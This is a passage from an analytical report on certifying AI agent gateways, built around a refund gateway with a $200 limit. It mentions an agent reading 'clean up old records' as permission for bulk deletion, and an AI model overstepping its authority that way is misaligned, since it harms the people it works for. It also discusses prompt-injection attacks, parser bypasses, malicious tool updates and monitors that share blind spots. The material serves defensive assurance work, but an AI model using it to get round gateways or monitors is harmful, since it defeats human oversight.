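A judge that consults a second language model is still at L0, because the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Yin contrasts the scale with the Common Criteria EALs, which grade how thorough an evaluation was. A laboratory could in principle examine an L0 judge very thoroughly and confirm that its verdicts rest only on a model's opinion. The scale has had little testing, since the only raters besides Yin were language models, but the question behind it is a good one for buyers to ask about any perfect score.

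Asking this question can also improve the design. A vendor could replace part of the judge's task with facts the gateway can look up, such as whether the order exists, whether it belongs to this customer and whether the shop has already refunded it. Each check moves part of the decision from the model to the fixed part of the gateway.

### Products built from evaluated parts

A gateway that contains a certified signing library and a certified policy engine can still be insecure because of how the two interact. Common Criteria states that using one certified component underneath another gives no formal assurance about their interaction. It therefore has separate packages for "composed" products, which are assembled from parts that have each been evaluated or are being evaluated.

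At CAP-A, the lowest of the three levels, evaluators test the interfaces that one component relies on in the other and review the combination for vulnerabilities. CAP-B adds design information and resistance to attackers with Basic attack potential, and CAP-C raises that resistance to Enhanced-Basic. The levels stop there because evaluators don't get enough design information about the components to imitate a stronger attacker. A gateway made of two EAL5 components could therefore reach only Enhanced-Basic in a CAP evaluation.

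Common Criteria also has a package for a product built on an already evaluated base. Evaluators receive a report from the base's evaluation and check that the new design follows the base's guidance. This check addresses the kind of mistake made in the Minerva case, where a smart card's developers seem to have called the unprotected functions of a certified library.

Neither route has an obvious place for the language model that judges refunds, because every component needs its own evaluation and nobody has settled how to evaluate such a judge. A vendor can leave the judge outside the target of evaluation, but this works well only if the judge cannot weaken the evaluated part. If the gateway pays a refund only when both the fixed rule and the judge approve, the $200 limit holds even if an attacker completely controls the judge, which can at worst refuse legitimate refunds. In a design like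 *AgentBouncer*, where the model decides the requests that the fixed profile doesn't cover, the model's mistakes can let a harmful action through, so an evaluation of the profile alone supports a much narrower claim.

### What an update does to the evidence

Common Criteria distinguishes the assurance a product has when its evaluation ends from the maintenance of that assurance while the product is in use. Maintaining assurance is a particular problem for agent gateways because so many parties can make changes that affect it. The vendor releases new versions, the shop edits its rules, tool makers update their tools, and a model provider may replace the language model.

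| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence that needs renewing |
|---|---|---|
| The shop raises the refund limit | Tests of the software that applies the rules | Tests of the limit |
| The vendor releases a new gateway version | The validation of an unchanged signing library | Results for everything the new code could affect |
| The shop connects a new tool | Tests of the rules for other tools | Checks for bypass routes, and the judge's error rate |
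| The agent gets a new language model | Tests of the fixed rules | Attack success rates for the whole system |
| The judge gets a new language model | Tests of the fixed rules, and checks for bypass routes | All results for the judge |
| The shop opens a network route or issues a new key | Tests of the fixed rules | Checks for bypass routes |

Changing the model can have a large effect on a gateway's results. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Enkrypt's attack figure rose from 11.3% with GPT-5.1 to 38.0% with GPT-5.4. The number of tools also matters. With GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's software, agents behind LiteLLM completed 75.3% of ordinary tasks, but 57.3% after the researchers added 1,500 irrelevant tools.

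Tool updates can be malicious. Kodathala cites a package for sending email through MCP that had 15 clean releases before its maker added code to steal messages. Someone who had tested any of the first 15 would have been right to approve it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a gateway that stores a hash of each tool's description when someone approves the tool, so that later changes to the description can be detected. But a tool's maker can change the code without changing the description, and the hash will still match.

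Rule changes are easier to track. Fernandez recommends recording the policy version in each permission token, so that nobody can quietly change the rules behind a permission an agent already holds. A vendor could attach a hash of the rules, the model's version and the list of tools to every published test result. Buyers could then at least check whether the result describes the system they have.

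Some updates remove a fault altogether. The July 2026 version of MCP has no protocol sessions, so the session-reuse fault that Guan found cannot occur there. Gateways that also support older versions still need the fix, and the faults in reading and translating requests can occur with or without sessions.

### Should only the fixed part carry a level?

One position is that an assurance level should cover only the fixed part of the gateway. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's security should work like an operating system's, which has to protect the machine even if a user is careless or deceived. They treat the language model as untrusted and want protections that hold even if an attacker controls it. On this view, a level for the judge would be misleading because it would cover only attacks that someone had already tried, and it could become outdated with the next model. A level for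 the $200 rule would keep the same meaning as long as nobody changed the gateway or the rule.

The opposing position is that this leaves out much of what buyers want to know. A dishonest customer who asks for $150 back on an item that arrived intact breaks no fixed rule. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion. A fixed rule can block or allow all bulk deletions, but it cannot determine whether the person intended this one. Kodathala concedes that a gateway with only fixed checks cannot stop a series of calls that are each permitted but harmful together. A shop may buy a gateway mainly for such cases, and a high assurance level that excludes them without clear notice could give it false confidence, much as EAL4 did for some buyers of Windows 2000.

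The first position is right about levels, because a level implies that the result will hold for buyers who were not part of the test, and there is no good basis yet for assuming that about a language model's judgments. Buyers still need information about the judge, as the second position holds. The vendor can publish it as dated test results that include the model's version, the number and source of the tests, the effort put into attacks, and how many legitimate refunds the judge refused. For the refund gateway, the label might list a laboratory's EAL2 evaluation of the $200 limit and a November test, without adaptive attacks, in which the judge rejected all 300 unjustified requests.

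## Which claims can a self-declared tier support?

A self-declared tier can support a claim when a sceptical buyer can recheck the evidence. For the refund gateway, that covers the refund limit (claim 2) and part of the claim about records (claim 3). The vendor's own evidence cannot establish the other four claims as worded, although it can support narrower versions of some.

### Evidence that a buyer can recheck

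Suppose the vendor says that the gateway passed all 300 of its refund tests. The buyer has to trust that the vendor ran them, on the version now on sale, with the rules in blocking mode. If the vendor publishes the test programs, the buyer can run them on its own copy of the gateway and rely much less on the vendor's honesty.

| Evidence | What the buyer can do | What the buyer still has to trust |
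|---|---|---|
| Open source code | Read it, or pay someone to read it | That the vendor built the product from this code |
| Reproducible build | Compile the code and compare the result with the product, byte for byte | That the code does the right thing |
| Published tests | Run them again | That they include the cases that matter |
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker again | That the vendor proved the right statement about an accurate model |
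| Signed receipt | Check the signature with the public key | That the gateway recorded every call, and did so truthfully |
| Screenshot, test summary or tier badge | Read it | Nearly everything |

These kinds of evidence work best together. Open code is of limited use to a buyer unless a reproducible build shows that the product was built from it, and even then it doesn't show how the product behaves when it runs. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates released versions of agents from 0 to 7 stripes and allows no more than two without evidence from actual runs. Its trial covered 30 public code repositories and used only code and documentation. Seventeen releases got one stripe and one got two. For the other 12, the language models acting as judges had not seen the files they needed. Nobody has validated the levels yet, but the two-stripe cap makes sense because a vendor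 can write an approval gate that doesn't work.

Recheckable evidence also helps only if someone rechecks it. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes a cryptographic library whose status file listed one module as fully verified. A comment in the module described only a weaker check, and the default build skipped the module's proofs. One of those proofs contained a false statement that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The false statement had been in the public repository for more than ten months.

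Symbolic Software sells security reviews and was in a public dispute with Cryspen, which had written that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Anyone can open the files and check, whereas a private test report would have left outsiders to decide which company to believe.

### Cheaper proofs

A machine-checked proof is the strongest recheckable evidence a vendor could offer for the refund limit, but until recently such proofs took more work than almost any vendor could manage. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose 8,700 or so lines of code took 20 person-years to verify.

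Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a much bigger project, in which Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

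The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic restated the aim of each test as a claim that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these test programs, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, checked each step. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts Claude's output at a billion lines. That is more than anyone could read, but with Rocq checking them, the proofs themselves don't need to be read.

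The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs on a model of one type of processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The libraries may still have other kinds of bugs. Claude patched bugs it found along the way, so some of the proofs are about repaired code. Anthropic invited outsiders to verify the work but published only selected materials, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes. Outsiders can recheck the published proofs but have to rely on Anthropic's account of the rest.

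Eight days later, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 announced a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running a compiled program on x86, the processor family in most servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). The project combines AI models with expert guidance and aims to produce a method others can reuse.

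A gateway vendor could therefore plausibly afford a proof about its amount check, which is a small piece of code. That proof would need more preparation than Anthropic's proofs. Anthropic could take "does not crash" from existing tests because it means much the same for every program, but someone has to specify correctly what "refuses refunds above the limit" means for this particular gateway.

### Why a proof is only as good as its specification

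A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from given definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that people still have to judge whether the model matches the program and whether the specification matches what they wanted.

An AI system can make mistakes when it writes a model of a program from the source code. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written models of real systems scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When asked to model one database, Claude essentially wrote the textbook version of the algorithm, which had little to do with the database. Proofs about compiled code avoid much of this problem because they are about the program itself, but, as Keles notes, they still depend on accurate models of the processor and operating system.

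The specification can be too weak or missing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-written programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The study reproduced a published method with a newer model and ran it on simple programming tasks. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those it accepted contained no statement of what the result should be. Only 1.9% tied the proof to a separately defined specification. The checker still established some properties of the others, such as that they finish running, and a program without a separate specification may still be correct. But a buyer who read "99.1% verified" would probably assume that much more had been proved.

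Tying the proof to a specification helps only if the specification is strict enough to rule out wrong programs. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. Every verified program in their own system had a proof tied to a specification, yet 11.5% of them on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

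The refund limit has the same weakness. A gateway that refuses every call satisfies the statement "no refund above $200 goes through", so the vendor should also prove that permitted refunds go through. Even then, the proof might not cover split refunds or the flaw with two amount fields.

Code next to the proved part can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer used Claude to attack an implementation of zlib, a common compression format. Other AI agents had written its compression and decompression code and proved it correct. The 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but they did find a serious one in the system that runs programs written in Lean, the proof language, and a crash in the code that reads archive files, which had no proofs. The lack of memory errors in the proved code is good evidence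 for proofs. The other failures are a warning for gateways, because a vendor might well prove the amount check but not the code that reads the message.

Keles proposes that nobody should call software "formally verified". A vendor should instead name the properties it has proved, what it trusts and what it has not proved. For the refund gateway, that might read: "We proved that version 4.1 forwards no single refund call above $200, assuming that the refund tool reads the amount as our gateway does." The buyer can then consider one sentence instead of thousands of lines of code. The stated assumption might also prompt someone to ask what happens if the message contains two amounts.

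### What a signed receipt proves

A valid signature shows that nobody without the key has altered a receipt, but not that the gateway issued a receipt for every call or that the refund took place.

Assay, an open-source gateway for MCP, labels each claim in its records as verified, self-reported, inferred or absent. Its documentation describes an "allow" as a decision to forward the call, "never proof the action happened". A "success" reply from the refund tool is only the tool's own report, so a shop that wants to know whether $150 left its account has to check with the payment provider.

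Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can survive:

- **Grade 0:** the agent's own account of what it did
- **Grade 1:** logs that the agent cannot change but the company running it can
- **Grade 2:** records that an outside witness has fixed, so that later tampering shows
- **Grade 3:** records made inside protected hardware, so that the company cannot fabricate them in the first place

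If the shop holds both the signing key and the only log, its receipts are at grade 1, however good the cryptography is.

Even grade 3 evidence may cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that "integrity is not coverage" and cite a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which the software read at most 8,388,608 bytes of each page. For 74 addresses it returned exactly that many bytes, so it had probably cut those pages off. A hash of those bytes is correct, and a witness could sign it, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page.

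They therefore want each important record to state whether the observation was complete, what it was based on and what it left out. The refund gateway's vendor could attach a note such as "all refund calls received through MCP in November, except for two hours when the log was offline". Readers of the log would then know not to draw conclusions about refunds made by other routes.

Protected hardware can reduce the need to trust the shop's administrators. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a gateway that checks its rules inside a sealed area of the processor, which the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which code and rules it loaded, and an outsider can check the signature against the chip maker's published keys. This would expose an administrator who secretly swapped the $200 rule for a $2,000 one.

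Siddique, who is promoting a project that works this way, acknowledges that the chip's statement does not show that the rules are right, and that the records cover only what happens at the gateway, not inside the refund tool. Researchers have also extracted the signing keys from such chips with equipment costing less than $1,000, although they needed physical access to the machine. In July 2026 the project's software was still a preview for developers.

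### Claims that need someone else

A vendor can demonstrate claim 1, that every tool call passes through the gateway, only in a reference installation, but it can state which kind of gateway it sells. Errico distinguishes four designs with different trust properties: a gateway on the protocol, checks built into the agent's code, monitoring in the operating system's kernel, and hooks that the vendor of a hosted agent provides. A kernel monitor can detect a direct web request from the agent's machine, which would not pass through a protocol gateway. Assay, for instance, can optionally block outgoing connections in the Linux kernel. A vendor could also supply a set of bypass attempts for the shop to run on its own network.

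For claim 4, on detecting hidden instructions, a vendor can publish the attacks it used to measure its detection rate. Buyers can then rerun the test, but attackers can study the published attacks and the vendor can tune the detector to them. Over time, a high score may mean little more than that the detector was tuned to the test. Tests by an outsider who keeps the attacks secret avoid this problem, but buyers must then trust the outsider.

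A vendor's own attack tests are weak support for claim 5, on skilled attackers, because the people who overlooked a flaw when they built the gateway may overlook it again when they test it. The same applies to AI testers. Ghanem and Al-Bander analyse an AI system and an AI auditor that each miss a given fault with probability *p*. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the probability that both miss the fault is

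*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the gateway's language model judge and the model the vendor uses to review its decisions each miss 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of attacks get past both. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, and at a correlation of 1 the reviewer adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of reviewers of the same kind would help less than two independent ones. A vendor that tests its judge with the same language model the judge runs on should therefore expect to miss many of the judge's errors.

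A vendor cannot establish claim 6, that its tier means the same as another vendor's, because it does not control how strictly the other vendor tested.

| Claim | What the vendor's own evidence can establish | What a sceptical buyer still takes on trust | What would remove or reduce that need | Can a self-declared tier support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every tool call passes through the gateway | Coverage of the routes in a reference installation | That the shop's agent has no other route | Bypass tests at the shop, a payment key that only the gateway holds, and a comparison of refunds with receipts | No, only for the reference installation |
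| 2. The gateway refuses refunds above the limit | Refusal of single calls, in a named version and configuration | That the tests or proofs cover unusual messages | Published tests, a reproducible build, and a proof whose specification the buyer has read | Yes, if it names the version and settings |
| 3. Nobody can alter the records undetected | Detection of changes by anyone without the key | That the key holder is honest and no receipts are missing | An outside witness, and a comparison with the payment provider's records | In part |
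| 4. The gateway detects malicious instructions | A detection rate for one set of attacks on one date | That real attacks resemble the test attacks | Secret tests by an outsider, which reduce the need but do not remove it | No, only the measured rate |
| 5. The gateway withstands a skilled attacker | That the vendor's own testers did not get in | The testers' skill, effort and candour | Attacks by an outside laboratory at a stated grade, which also only reduce the need | No |
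| 6. The tier means the same as another vendor's | Nothing about the other vendor | That both met the same requirements under equally strict checks | Shared requirements and tests, and checkers who answer to neither vendor | No |

The "yes" for claim 2 depends on what the vendor publishes. A bare tier badge would not earn it.

### What a proper declaration contains

ISO/IEC 17050, an international standard first published in 2004, sets rules for self-declaration in the form of a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier takes responsibility for stating that something meets specified requirements. The document must identify the issuer and the product, list the standards or other requirements that the product meets, state any limits on the declaration's validity, and include the date, the place and an authorised person's signature.

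The declaration must rest on the results of an assessment, which the supplier, a customer or an outside laboratory may carry out. The second part of the standard covers the supporting documents, such as a description of the product, the test methods and the results. The supplier must also have a procedure for reconsidering the declaration if the design or the requirements change significantly, or if new information suggests that the product no longer conforms. For example, if a researcher reported the flaw with two amount fields, the vendor of the refund gateway would have to reconsider its declaration.

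A declaration that follows the standard can still be false, but it gives a buyer a named person, a product and a list of requirements to check it against. A tier badge on a product page usually has none of these.

### The case for letting vendors declare

The best argument for self-declared tiers is speed. A gateway may have a dozen releases a year, and a vendor with automated tests can publish a new declaration with each one. A FIPS 140 validation takes months, even for a small module that seldom changes. When a vendor repairs a newly discovered flaw, a current declaration about the repaired version may be more useful than an old certificate for the vulnerable one.

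Small companies and volunteer projects can also afford self-declaration. If only laboratory-tested gateways could carry a tier, large vendors would have an advantage largely unrelated to the quality of their products, and many buyers might have no information about gateways from smaller developers.

Preparing a declaration can also improve the product. A team that has to write down its exact claim about the refund limit may discover that nobody has tested a refund of exactly $200, or that two engineers disagree about split refunds. The vendor benefits even if no customer reads the declaration, but it benefits much less if the form has only a single box marked "refund controls: yes".

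Finally, a specific public statement gives buyers and regulators something to hold the vendor to.

### What a false claim can cost

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about security. In 2020 it accused Zoom, the video call company, of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but had to accept regular outside assessments. The FTC also pursues companies that issue labels. TRUSTe, whose privacy seal appeared on many untrustworthy websites, agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000 over allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised.

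Companies that sell to the government face a harsher law, the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties. Insiders who report a false claim can receive a share of the recovery, and they are often the only people who know that a self-assessment is wrong.

One case under this law concerned a defence contractor's self-assessed score. According to the Department of Justice, MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, close to the maximum of 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. The company did not correct the reported score until June 2023, after investigators had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

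Georgia Tech paid $875,000 the same year over allegations that included reporting a score for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. Illumina, which makes gene sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million over allegations that it had falsely claimed its software met security standards. The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. The Illumina case is the closest parallel to a gateway vendor that declares a tier its product does not meet.

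Liability still leaves large gaps. MORSECORP's score took more than two years to change, and an outsider had to find the error first. Enforcement is also unpredictable. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023, partly over a security statement on its website, and dropped the case in November 2025. A small vendor with few assets may not be worth suing. Vague statements are also harder to prove false, so a vendor that fears a lawsuit may prefer "enterprise-grade protection" to a precise claim about refunds. Liability therefore supports self-declared tiers best when the scheme requires precise statements.

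### Where other schemes stop accepting self-declaration

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 has three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. A scheme under the Act may let manufacturers assess their own products, but only at "basic" and only if the products are low-risk. A manufacturer that does so takes responsibility for its statement and must keep its technical documents available to the national authority. "Substantial" is meant to cover attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" is meant to cover attackers with significant skills and resources. Both require a certificate from someone other than the manufacturer. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Act, so the limit on self-assessment may change.

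Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020 with home routers and smart home hubs, has four levels. Level 1 sets basic requirements, such as having no universal default password, and Level 2 adds requirements for how the developer designs and maintains the product. At both levels the developer declares that the device meets the requirements and supplies supporting evidence, and the Cyber Security Agency issues the label. From Level 3 an approved laboratory must analyse the device's software, and at Level 4 the laboratory also tries to break into the device.

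Both schemes accept the maker's word about basic features but require outside assessment once the label implies resistance to capable attackers. On that principle, a self-declared gateway tier could include the refund limit and the signature on receipts, but not claim 5. Some newer proposals for AI systems similarly limit the level that self-tested evidence can support, whereas OSSASAI accepts self-assessment at a level intended to protect against organised crime.

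### An overstated tier description, rewritten

In August 2026, Airia presented AARM conformance as proof that its gateway catches every agent action. The announcement would benefit from a rewrite. It includes the product, specification and date, but omits the version, the configuration, a description of the evidence and the name of whoever verified the result.

Suppose the refund gateway's vendor adds the functions that AARM Core requires, releases the result as version 5.0 and goes through the same review. It could publish this instead:

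> On 3 August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's AARM working group accepted our evidence that Refund Gateway 5.0 meets the six Core requirements of AARM 1.0. We ran the tests ourselves, in a reference installation with all rules in blocking mode, and no outside laboratory has repeated them. The gateway refused all 300 refund calls above $200 that we sent through MCP. We did not test refunds split across several calls. The gateway cannot stop an agent that reaches the payment provider by another route, so customers need to close those routes and check them. Our test programs, the results and a hash of the tested software are on our website. This statement applies only to version 5.0 and expires on 3 February 2027. Our head of engineering has signed it.

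The details are invented, but any vendor that has been through the review should have the real ones. A buyer could recheck the refund tests, find the gateway in the registry, and see that the shop is responsible for the network. Few product pages have room for the full statement, so the vendor could put a short version beside the logo and link it to the full one. The short version could read, "AARM Core, version 5.0. Tested by us, evidence reviewed by the AARM working group, August 2026."

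## What would an accredited scheme for agent gateways require?

An accredited scheme would need written requirements for gateways, tests that different laboratories can repeat, and an outside body that checks whether the laboratories are competent to run them. AARM supplies a first set of requirements, but the other two appear to be missing. Many of the organisations that could provide them already exist. The remaining work is mostly writing the tests and separating roles that some current schemes combine.

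### An owner that vendors do not control

A scheme's owner approves the requirements, sets the rules for assessors and holds the trademark. It needs vendors' help, because they know the products best, but a vendor that helps write the requirements can steer them towards what its own product already does. Outsiders can find it hard to judge whether this has happened. For example, Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) lists the voice AI company ElevenLabs among those that gave technical input to AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and ElevenLabs was also the first company to get the certificate. ElevenLabs may not have steered the requirements in its own favour, since companies that work on a standard are usually early to adopt it.

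For gateways, vendors could draft and comment on requirements freely but hold at most a third of the votes on them, and have no vote on whether a particular product passes. Buyers, researchers and payment companies could hold the rest. The scheme's owner should publish every vote and should not sell consultancy, testing or insurance.

The owner also has to define who may assess gateways. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the accord with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a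 company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit commercially from stricter rules, but the argument is sound. A gateway scheme with the same gap could not support claim 6, that one vendor's tier means the same as another's.

### A protection profile for gateways

AARM is a reasonable starting point. Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) divides it into seven components: action mediation, context accumulation, a policy engine, an approval service, a deferral service, receipt generation and telemetry export. A base profile could cover mediation, the policy engine and receipts, which a laboratory can test in much the same way on any gateway. Approval, deferral and telemetry could be optional modules. Context accumulation can be added later if it mainly informs a language model's judgment.

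The base profile would cover these threats:

- A mistaken or manipulated agent sends a call that the customer's rules forbid.
- An attacker writes a message that the gateway and the tool read differently.
- An attacker makes the policy check fail in the hope that calls will get through.
- Someone changes the rules without permission, or alters or deletes receipts.

It would also assume that the customer's network sends every tool call through the gateway, that the administrators who set the rules are competent and honest, and that the refund tool carries out the call it receives. The first assumption is convenient for vendors, as the "benign environment" assumption was for Microsoft with Windows 2000. The scheme should therefore print it next to the mark, and the profile should require vendors to help customers check it, as in the last row below.

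| Requirement | Test that every laboratory would run |
|---|---|
| 1. Forward no call without a decision to allow it | Send permitted and forbidden refunds through every interface, and compare them with what reaches a dummy refund tool |
| 2. Forward only what the gateway checked | Send calls with two amounts, very long bodies and odd encodings. The dummy tool must receive either nothing or the values that the gateway checked. |
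| 3. Refuse when no decision is possible | Disconnect the rule store, corrupt a rule and overload the gateway. No call may reach the tool. |
| 4. Make changes to records detectable | Edit, reorder and delete receipts, including the newest, with an administrator's rights |
| 5. Control and record changes to the rules | Try to raise the limit or switch to log-only mode without permission, then do it with permission and check that later receipts show the change |
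| 6. Help the customer to verify the installation | Run the vendor's bypass tests on a laboratory network with several open routes to the tool. The tests must find all of them. |

Most current receipts fall short of requirement 4, which has to hold even against the shop's own administrators. To meet it, a vendor would have to send copies or hashes of the receipts to an outside witness. The profile could also require a FIPS 140-validated signing module, so that laboratories evaluating gateways need not test the module again.

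The profile leaves out claim 4, on detecting hidden instructions, and the error rate of any language model judge. Vendors could publish dated test results for both, but these would not be part of the certificate.

#### Would the requirements go out of date?

Gateways may be too new for anyone to know the right requirements. MCP dropped sessions in July 2026, for example, and a profile written a year earlier might have included a whole requirement about them. The profile should therefore describe results, such as "forward only what the gateway checked", and leave techniques to the vendor. The owner could then keep the six requirements stable for two years and update the attack messages and protocol details every quarter.

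AIUC-1 already changes quarterly. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large set of controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard. Frequent revision keeps a standard current, but two certificates issued six months apart may cover different things. A gateway certificate should therefore state which versions of the requirements and tests were used.

A profile can also lead vendors to build for its six tests and nothing else. To prevent this, the scheme could reserve a fifth of each evaluator's time for attacks the evaluator chooses. Laboratories would differ more in this part than in the fixed tests, so the public report should describe the two separately.

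### Laboratories accredited for these tests

Accreditation only helps if it covers the right work. The British certification company BSI (unrelated to the German agency with the same initials) carries out part of the AIUC-1 audit. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists the company's ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from three accreditation bodies as one reason to choose it. This accreditation is genuine, but it covers auditing how an organisation manages AI, not testing an agent. A gateway laboratory's accreditation should name the profile and the test methods, with their versions.

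An industry group can set additional rules for laboratories. The FIDO Alliance (2021), which develops standards for passwordless login, has a laboratory policy for one of its certification programmes. The policy has sections on third-party accreditation, independence, security, technical expertise and the scope of each laboratory's accreditation. The Cloud Security Alliance could write a similar policy for AARM.

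The scheme would also need to test whether different laboratories reach the same result. Once a year, the scheme's owner could hide ten flaws in a copy of a gateway and send it to every laboratory. A good laboratory with an 80% chance of finding each flaw would find five or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a score that low would be a good reason to investigate. A weak laboratory with a 50% chance of finding each flaw would score that low about 62% of the time in one round, and at least once in two rounds about 86% of the time. These figures assume that the flaws are equally hard to find and that finding one does not affect the chance of finding another. The comparison would still be much better evidence than a review of the laboratories' paperwork.

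### How to choose and pay evaluators

Vendors should pay for evaluations but should not choose the laboratory. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more truthfully once plants no longer picked or paid them directly. Each vendor could pay a fixed fee into a common fund. The scheme owner would then assign a laboratory at random from those with the right accreditation and available staff, and a second laboratory would repeat about one evaluation in ten.

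Vendors might reasonably object to handing source code to a laboratory that also works for a competitor. The rules could let a vendor reject one laboratory if the vendor gives a reason and the scheme owner publishes the rejection. They should also bar a laboratory from testing any gateway it helped design or repair.

Random assignment does little if there are only two laboratories, since a vendor will soon have worked with both. It also doesn't stop a laboratory from trying to please vendors in general. The yearly comparison with hidden flaws protects better against this, because it exposes laboratories that regularly find fewer flaws than others.

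*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar safeguards for audits of leading AI companies, including published financial relationships, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It calls for several auditors or audit teams at its two highest levels of assurance, and at the third level someone other than the company must pay.

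### The certificate and how to lose it

A certification body separate from the laboratory would review the results and decide whether to certify the gateway. Because most of the tests are automated, the body could easily rerun a sample on its own copy of the gateway, which would be a stronger check than reading the laboratory's report.

The mark should show the product version and the profile version, and link to a public register that holds the security target, the laboratory's report and the current status. The owner should trademark both the "certified" and "evaluated" versions of the mark, so that a vendor cannot repeat what APACS did with card terminals.

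EUCC's minimum yearly sample of 4% would be too small for a scheme with 20 certificates, because it comes to less than one product a year. The certification body should instead retest every certified gateway once a year, using a copy it obtains as an ordinary customer. If the vendor runs the gateway as a cloud service, the certification body could open an account.

Vendors also need deadlines for reporting flaws. Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours. The scheme could use the same deadlines for notices to the certification body, so that vendors in the EU would have only one timetable.

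The scheme needs its own definition of an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that organisations tell affected parties, the government and the public about incidents in which AI agents break out of their controls. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for developers that train or test very capable agents. Its definition covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. A $450 refund caused by a planted instruction would fall outside that definition, although a gateway should prevent this kind of failure. For gateways, the definition should include any forbidden call that reached a tool, whatever caused it.

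The certification body would suspend a vendor that misses a deadline until the vendor reports. If the vendor hides a flaw, or cannot fix one that violates any of the six requirements, the body should withdraw the certificate and keep the entry in the register, marked as withdrawn. AIUC-1 shows why these rules should be public from the start. Its certificates last 12 months and depend on quarterly tests, but according to Mindgard, AIUC has published no procedure for when an agent fails one.

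### Which updates keep the certificate?

The most common objection to certification is that it is too slow for software with a dozen releases a year. A change rule can remove much of the delay by matching the amount of retesting to what the update touches. For version 4.1 of the refund gateway, it might work as follows:

| Update | Effect on the certificate | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A new dashboard or clearer error messages | Keeps it | The vendor reruns the public tests and files the results |
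| The shop lowers its limit from $200 to $150 | Keeps it | Nothing, because the evaluation covered limits as a setting |
| A new language model in a judge that can only refuse refunds | Keeps it | The vendor publishes new test results for the judge |
| An urgent fix for a security flaw | Keeps it for 60 days | The vendor releases the fix at once, and the laboratory tests it within that time |
| Changes to the code that reads messages or applies rules, or support for a new version of MCP | Needs a partial retest | The laboratory repeats the tests for requirements 1 to 3 |
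| A new signing library or receipt store | Needs a partial retest | The laboratory repeats the tests for requirement 4 |
| A different policy engine | Ends it | The vendor applies for a new evaluation |
| A judge that can approve refunds above the limit | Ends it | The same, and the product may no longer fit the profile |

Which code changed matters more for a gateway than how much, so a threshold like NIST's 30% of security features would work badly. For example, a one-line change to the message parser could undo the refund limit.

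Vendors would have an incentive to call every update minor, so at the first evaluation the laboratory could list every file that can affect a decision or a receipt, including files from outside libraries, and record a hash of each. A release that changes any of those hashes would need a partial retest, however the vendor describes the change, unless it qualifies as an urgent fix. The list would have to be reviewed whenever new files appear, since a vendor could otherwise move sensitive code into an unlisted file.

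The 60-day rule for urgent fixes carries some risk, because customers would run a rushed fix under a certificate before any laboratory had examined it. Leaving them on the vulnerable version is usually worse. The register should label the fixed version "fix under test".

Small changes can also add up, so the gateway should go through another full evaluation after three years or ten partial retests, whichever comes first.

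### What it would cost

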